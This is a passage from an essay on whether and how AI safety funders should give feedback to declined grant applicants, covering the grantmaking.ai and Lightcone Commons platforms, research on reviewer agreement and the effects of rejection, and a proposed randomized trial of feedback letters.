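An open platform can go further and let applicants see the discussion of their own project. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) announced a public database of AI safety organisations, researchers and projects that need money, with comments and endorsements. The platform's builders complained that what experienced grantmakers think of a project "lives in private conversations". They planned a $1 million round to test the platform, and promised to make all applications, reviews and funding decisions public so that people could learn what got funded and why.

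The round opened on 29 June 2026. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 per successful application. Anton Makiievskyi funded it, and the reviewers were Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. Anyone who applied by 13 July was guaranteed priority review, and the organisers aimed to finish all decisions by 28 July. Applicants could therefore read what strangers thought of their ideas and get a decision within a month.

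The promise of openness had weakened a little by the launch. Applications were now "mostly public", with some sensitive details reasonably kept private. The announcement also invited funders, but not applicants, to ask for access to private comments from reviewers and other funders. A declined applicant could read the public comments, but the people who made the decision might have given their reasons in the private ones.

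The organisers set aside $100,000, a tenth of the budget, for the best commenters to regrant to projects of their choice. This is a clever answer to grantmakers' usual objection that they have no time, because most of the feedback comes from people who aren't making the decisions. Those people gain some influence over funding if their comments are useful. The organisers also hoped that people who wrote good reviews would become grantmakers and so ease the staff shortage that keeps feedback scarce.

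A public answer can also help many people at once. Under the announcement, someone who volunteered in AI safety alongside a full-time job said that $5,000 would be no use to them. They wanted funders to pledge money that would be paid only if the total was enough for them to quit their job. A team member told them to simply apply for the smallest amount that would let them quit, such as $30,000 for six months. The team also thought there was plenty of money and a shortage of great applicants. Anyone who read this before applying knew how to set a minimum budget and that a rejection would probably not be for lack of funds.

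When a reader asked before the launch what analysis they had done, the builders acknowledged three risks: low-quality reviews might direct money to harmful projects, people might act to win public approval, and public criticism could hurt the people and projects it targeted. They had not decided how to handle negative comments. One idea was to have an AI system check them, and another was to show them only to verified funders.

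Hiding negative comments would protect applicants from embarrassment, but it would also remove the feedback that declined applicants most need. A refusal accompanied by five friendly endorsements is more confusing than a refusal alone. If the platform restricts who can read criticism, the applicant is the obvious person to include.

Another reader worried that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on names they recognised. The reader suggested collecting everyone's first impressions privately and then comparing them with their views after the discussion. The organisers agreed this was a good idea. They had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

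Herding would mislead applicants as well as funders. Suppose that half of all projects are worth funding and that each commenter judges a project correctly 70% of the time. If three people independently call a project weak, the chance that they are right is about 93%. If the second and third follow the first, the chance is only 70%, but the applicant still sees three negative comments. The applicant might then abandon a project because of one person's opinion. Collecting first impressions privately would fix this with little effort, and the organisers could publish them afterwards.

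Open review also makes refusals visible. When LTFF offered public feedback in 2019, declined applicants could choose whether to reveal the rejection. On grantmaking.ai, anyone can look up a public application and see that no grant followed. Confident people with other sources of income may not mind, but someone applying for their first grant might prefer a private refusal with no explanation. The builders were willing to exclude anyone who did not want to be in the database, but that doesn't help someone who wants both funding and privacy.

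The round's outcome is unclear. Manifund, which handled the payments, lists the round's terms, reviewers and dates but no grants, and the organisers do not seem to have published the results or what they told declined applicants. Some of those applicants may have been considered again, because Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the platform into its own first round.

### Shared with everyone except the applicant

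Lightcone Commons also shares a great deal of information, but mainly among funders and evaluators. By default, they can see each evaluator's ranking, called a funding order. Evaluators choose who can read their written explanations, which are meant for people deciding where to send money.

Evaluators' pay also gives them more reason to write public assessments than individual feedback. They receive 2% of whatever funders give through them, so an evaluator who attracts $1 million earns $20,000. A well-argued assessment may persuade funders to give more through its evaluator, but evaluators aren't paid for sending helpful notes to declined applicants.

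Privacy lets evaluators be blunt with one another, but it also keeps applicants from correcting mistakes, which can do more harm over time. Habryka plans to let evaluators in later rounds read earlier comments about an organisation, if whoever wrote them made them widely visible. If an evaluator wrongly noted that a charity missed its last deadline, the mistake could count against the charity every three months without its knowledge, whereas on an open platform the charity could correct it the same day.

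Applicants may have less privacy than evaluators. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that funders, evaluators and direct grantors (people with a budget for immediate grants) can see an application by default. They may share it with outsiders for their opinions, and may say publicly that someone applied.

A declined applicant might still learn something by accident, because evaluators are free to publish their funding orders, including how much of each recommendation was filled. The order normally continues well past the point where the money runs out, so an applicant whose project is two places below that point can see that it was close to being funded, at least in that evaluator's view. A project's absence from the order is much less informative, since evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise.

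Lightcone Commons' method of allocating money makes it hard to give a single reason for a refusal, as does the method used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to SFF (2023), its S-Process software allocates some money on behalf of each Recommender in turn. On Lightcone Commons, people who want to fund the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one funder has $3 million and another has $1 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000 they both want to give.

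An applicant's result therefore depends on how much money the evaluators who liked the project have to direct. Suppose only one evaluator supports a $50,000 project, and ranks it just after $900,000 worth of others that nobody else helps fund. If the evaluator has $800,000 to direct, the applicant gets nothing. If the evaluator has $950,000, the applicant gets the full $50,000. The proposal is the same in both cases, so advice on improving it would not be relevant.

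But software that can calculate the grants can also report this. It could show one applicant that an evaluator had recommended the project but the budget was $100,000 too small to reach it. It could show another that three evaluators had read the proposal and none had ranked it. Nobody would have to write these messages, and they would not reveal any names or private comments. Evaluators willing to say more could do so under a pseudonym, which the platform already allows, making it harder for an applicant to hold a grudge against them.

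Habryka had expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and *Lightcone Commons* later put the figure at about $20 million. By mid-November 2026, the grants were settled and the platform's front page linked to a report on what the round had funded. The applicant FAQ still did not promise declined applicants an explanation.

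## What the evidence says on the disputed points

Grantmakers and applicants in AI safety disagree about several empirical questions, such as whether applicants make good use of feedback and whether rejections drive good researchers away. Most of the relevant research comes from public science funding and business competitions, where applicants are mostly salaried scientists or founders with something to sell.

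### Whether feedback changes what people do

In a new-venture competition, founders pitch a business to a panel of judges. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell (2021) compared competitions that privately told founders where they ranked with others that told them only whether they had won. Howell's 2017 working paper covers 4,328 ventures in 87 American competitions. In 34 of these, founders got an email with their overall rank and their rank on criteria such as team and technology. The organisers had not advertised this, so founders could not choose those competitions for the feedback.

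Howell measured the gap in survival between the lower and upper halves of the losers, with and without feedback. Comparing informed and uninformed losers directly would have been misleading, because ventures in the feedback competitions were more mature on average. A venture counted as surviving if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016. The lower half were 6.2 percentage points less likely to survive than the upper half where founders did not learn their rank, and 14.8 points less likely where they did. The extra 8.6 points is the estimated effect of learning of a low rank. About two-thirds of all ventures failed, so this is a 13% increase in abandonment, most of it within six months.

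Howell found that learning their rank encouraged near-winners to continue at least as much as it encouraged the weakest to stop, which is what supporters of rank bands hope for. The founders who stopped do not seem to have lost much by stopping. Among low-ranked ventures that never learned their rank, none went public and 3.2% found a buyer, apparently in minor deals.

If the 715 applicants LTFF left unfunded in 2023 had learned their rank and reacted the same way, about 31 people would have been affected. But an average of 17 judges scored each venture, and their rankings predicted which ventures would later attract investment. LTFF usually had one reader per application, and nobody has shown that its managers' judgements predict success. Founders reacted far less when there were fewer judges, which suggests that people discount a verdict based on few opinions and is mildly reassuring about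 over-updating. Few of the judges' firms ever invested in the ventures, though, so founders had less reason to please them than applicants have to please a funder.

The effect may also be larger for women. Howell estimated it at 18 points among women and 7 among men, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a funder that tells applicants their rank bands could lose women whose projects are as good as those of men who carry on.

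The founders in Howell's study learned where they ranked but not how to improve, so the study supports giving rank bands more than written reasons. There is less evidence on whether criticism makes projects better. Leatherbee, Motley and Katila studied 316 academic-led teams in *From critique to catalyst* and found that they frequently changed their business ideas in response to outsiders' criticism. Howell also mentions research by Wagner (2017) in which feedback generally led to better outcomes at Start-Up Chile, a programme for new companies. Founders can often learn from customers within months whether a change was an improvement, but someone who reshapes a research project to satisfy a funder may wait years to find out, and may never know.

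### How far evaluators agree

Fixing the problem named in a rejection helps an applicant little if the next evaluator doesn't consider it a problem. Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers by inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It ranges from 0, where one reviewer's score for an application doesn't help predict another's, to 1, where every reviewer gives the same application the same score.

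In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications, with about three reviewers per application. The estimated reliability of the scores was zero. The reviewers' written critiques agreed no better, which matters more here because applicants would look to the critiques for reasons. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

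Pier offered a partial explanation in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they converted a number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers might each find three weaknesses in the same proposal, and one would consider them fatal while the other thought them normal for a good project.

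The estimate of zero reliability exaggerates how much reviewers disagree. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the weak ones were missing. Reviewers may easily agree that one proposal is excellent and another hopeless, yet rank 25 good ones quite differently. Erosheva and colleagues analysed two sets of scores for applications ranging from the best to the worst, including 2,076 from NIH, and found reliability above 0.6, which is usually considered good. When they looked only at the top applications, estimates of zero became plausible again.

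Evaluators probably agree fairly well on which applications are long shots, so a funder can tell those applicants so with some confidence. Evaluators agree least about near misses, because these all fall within a narrow range of quality. Funders would most like to give near-miss applicants detailed reasons, but those reasons are the least likely to predict what another evaluator will think.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and newest study of reviewer agreement. It uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, including some closer in size to those in AI safety. The table shows the three non-government funders.

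| Funder | Applications analysed | Reviewers per application | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average score | Reviewers needed to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1,050 | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Foundation Dam | 1,716 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Kavli Trust | 297 | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |

AI safety funders are unlikely to assign eight reviewers to a $35,000 application. Finding and retraining harsh reviewers would not help much, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in how much they disagreed. Most of the rest was specific to particular applications. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

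To judge how much weight a single reader's decision deserves, suppose that a fund accepts 22% of applications, as LTFF did in 2023, that one reader's reliability is 0.25, and that scores follow a bell curve. A declined applicant sends the same application, unchanged, to a second reader who doesn't know about the first decision.

| What the first reader decided | Chance that the second reader accepts |
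|---|---|
| Unknown | 22% |
| Declined | 19% |
| Accepted | 33% |

On these assumptions, one refusal should hardly change an applicant's opinion of the project. SFF's advice to try again with new Recommenders looks sensible, and an applicant who spends months correcting one reader's complaint may be wasting time. The complaint matters more if the same person will read the next version, because reviewers tend to agree with their own earlier judgments. At a fund with five managers, an applicant would therefore benefit from knowing whether a reason came from one of them or all five, and whether the same people would read a new proposal.

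Managers at a small fund may agree more than academic reviewers do, since they talk to one another and share a view of what the money is for. Some AI safety funders could check this with little extra work, because they already have several people score the same application. SFF's 2025 round gives no reason to expect much better agreement, at least between people chosen for their different outlooks.

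### What refusal does to near misses

Applicants just above and just below a funding bar are much alike, so comparing them shows roughly what the rejection itself does. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked rejected applicants in a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to people who have recently finished a PhD. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.)

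| Later outcome | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |

After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more on average, not counting the first grant. The near misses were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or the country, but they applied less. If 59% of them had applied and a quarter of those had succeeded, as before, about 15% would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. That would have closed about 30% of the gap. Bol and colleagues suggest telling near misses exactly how close they came. They call this "costless", and it would cost little at an agency that already scores every applicant, but they didn't test whether it works.

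American evidence also suggests that rejection makes applicants more likely to leave. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed 623 young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant and 561 who narrowly won one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Surprisingly, the near misses who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and a larger share of their papers ranked in the top 5% of their field for citations (16.1% in the first five years, compared with 13.3% for the winners).

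People who persist after a refusal may look better merely because others left. If so, grantmakers have less reason to take comfort in the apparent benefit of refusal. Suppose there are 100 near misses and 100 narrow winners. Each group has 50 strong researchers, with hits making up 20% of their papers, and 50 ordinary ones, with hits making up 10%. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, and nobody improves.

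| | Strong researchers who stay | Ordinary researchers who stay | Share of papers that are hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the start | 50 | 50 | 15.0% |
| Winners after 20 leave at random | 40 | 40 | 15.0% |
| Near misses after 30 leave, mostly ordinary | 45 | 25 | 16.4% |

Applicants who narrowly missed a grant and stayed in the field do better than winners who stayed, although refusal taught nobody anything. Ordinary researchers can afford to stay if they get a grant but tend to leave if they don't, so the near misses who remain are a stronger group.

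Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by removing low-performing winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained, and the near misses still came out ahead. In the example, this would mean dropping ten more ordinary winners, which would raise the winners' share of hits to 15.7%. The near misses would still lead with 16.4%, even though refusal had helped nobody, because matching the number of people who leave does not fully correct for differences in who leaves.

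A larger replication makes this explanation more likely. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding cutoff who applied again, those first refused had more citations in the meantime than those first funded. But when the researchers included people who never reapplied, the two groups' citations were nearly the same. One of the paper's public reviewers added that the apparent benefit of a setback seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

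The replication confirmed that refused applicants are less likely to apply again. Among average-quality applicants, an estimated 29% of those refused applied again within five years, compared with 36% of those funded. But the effect on later funding was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of those funded later won another grant, compared with 18% of those refused. The replication tracked people only within the same funder, so someone who gave up on one agency and succeeded at another would be counted as unsuccessful.

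Vincent Traag, who led the replication, says in RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* that funders could do more to tell applicants how close they came to being funded and encourage the best to try again. This advice is reasonable, but the data show only that near-miss applicants drop out, not that a kinder or more informative letter would keep them. Howell's finding that near-winners carried on more often when they knew their rank is the best evidence that such a letter might help.

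A scientist who doesn't get an NIH grant usually still has a university post and can apply again. Someone who asked LTFF for six months' salary may have no job without the grant, so refusals could push more people out of AI safety than out of medicine. They could also push out fewer, because by 2026 a declined applicant had several other funders to try. The Dutch and American figures aren't enough to tell which is more likely.

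### What declined applicants think of their funders

Surveys show that declined applicants want better feedback, but it is less clear how much providing it improves their opinion of funders. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation, a British charity that funds the arts and social causes, had the Center for Effective Philanthropy survey its grant holders and declined applicants anonymously in autumn 2025. *Listening and learning* (Gillan-Thomas, 2026) reports that more useful feedback was among the improvements that declined applicants suggested most often. Many in both groups also found the application process onerous, particularly for small organisations.

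The foundation's reply would be familiar to applicants to AI safety funders: it said good feedback is valuable, but giving everyone detailed comments would take significantly more staff time. For now, it plans to shorten its first-stage forms, make its priorities clearer, and give fuller feedback to people who get further. Shorter forms would at least mean that applicants who get no feedback have spent less time applying.

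Gillan-Thomas gives no score for the feedback itself, and a list of requests doesn't show whether applicants who received reasons thought better of the foundation than those who didn't. Even a comparison between funders would be hard to interpret, because a funder that explains its rejections probably also answers emails, meets deadlines and receives fewer applications, any of which could raise its ratings. Applicants who came close to getting a grant are also likely to get more feedback, and may feel better about the process regardless of the feedback.

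The method would still suit AI safety funders. An anonymous survey, sent by an outside organisation some time after the decision, would avoid several weaknesses of the form on which applicants gave EA Funds 4.67 out of 5. The Center for Effective Philanthropy also lets a funder compare its results with other funders' and with its own earlier ones. A fund that began giving reasons for rejections could see whether declined applicants then rated it differently, although other changes in the same year might explain the difference.

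### What AI safety funders have not measured

The audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found no published comparison groups, matched or random, in addition to the missing follow-up of rejected applicants. The programmes that discussed what would have happened without them had asked their own participants. A fellow who now works in AI safety may sincerely credit the fellowship, but a rejected applicant with a similar record may have found a similar job without it.

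Grant funders have the same gap, and it affects their case for withholding feedback. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) explains that funders have scores for every application but usually see results only from those they fund, so they can learn that a grant disappointed them but not that a declined project succeeded elsewhere. The paper cites a study that found no evidence that proposals that divide reviewers turn out better, but the study had results for only 227 of 2,063 applications. The rest were unfunded, and probably included many that one reviewer loved and the others did not.

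A fund that doesn't know whether its refusals were right can't tell whether its reasons for them were good. It could learn a fair amount by checking public profiles and websites a year after each round to see whether declined projects went ahead, who paid for them, and whether the applicants still worked in the field. Checking 700 applicants at ten minutes each would take about 117 hours. Howell used much the same method to measure the survival of thousands of ventures.

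### A trial that a funder could run

Following up with declined applicants would show what happens after a refusal, but measuring the effect of an explanation requires a trial. Funders of modest size have run experiments on their own procedures. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly assigned 42 reviewers at Foundation Dam to receive either individual or general reports on their reviewing. A fund could randomly assign declined applicants, rather than reviewers, in the same way.

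Suppose a fund of LTFF's size declines 600 serious applications in a year. For each one, a manager picks a main reason and a rank band before knowing which letter the applicant will get, so managers can't take more care over the applicants who will see them. At five minutes per application, this takes 50 hours. Software then sends half of the applicants the usual refusal and the other half the refusal with the reason and the band. When the trial ends, the fund can send the comparison group their reasons too, so that nobody in it is permanently worse off.

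| What to record over the next year | How | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| New applications | The fund's records, and those of other funders that agree to share them | Whether feedback encourages near misses and deters long shots |
| The quality of those applications | Scores from evaluators who do not know which letter the applicant received | Whether feedback improves projects |
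| Whether people still work in AI safety | Public profiles and a short survey | Whether unexplained refusals drive people away |
| Changes applicants made because of the letter | A survey question, with answers judged by someone who knows the field | How common over-updating is |
| Replies, complaints and public rows | A log of each incident and the time it took | Whether angry applicants are a serious cost |

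The fund should choose these measures in advance and analyse near misses separately. If feedback works as Howell's results suggest, it will make some applicants more likely to try again and others less likely, and an overall average could hide this. Suppose that 20% of applicants normally try again, and that feedback raises the share to 40% among near misses, who make up a tenth of applicants, but lowers it to 18% among everyone else. The overall rate would rise only from 20% to 20.2%, and the fund might conclude that its letters had no effect.

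The trial would give a fairly good estimate of how often giving reasons angers applicants. If none of the 300 people who received reasons caused trouble, the true rate would very probably be below Wiblin's guess of 1%. The two least certain numbers in the earlier cost-benefit condition are the chance that feedback helps and the chance that it does harm, and the trial would replace both with estimates based on real applicants.

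It would be much less informative about near misses, because there would be only about 60, with 30 in each group. A fund would need about 105 near misses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Bol and colleagues found in applications (40% against 59%). Collecting that many would take one fund three and a half years. Four funds of the same size could do it in one year if they used the same letters and pooled their results. The funders on Lightcone Commons already share applications and evaluators.
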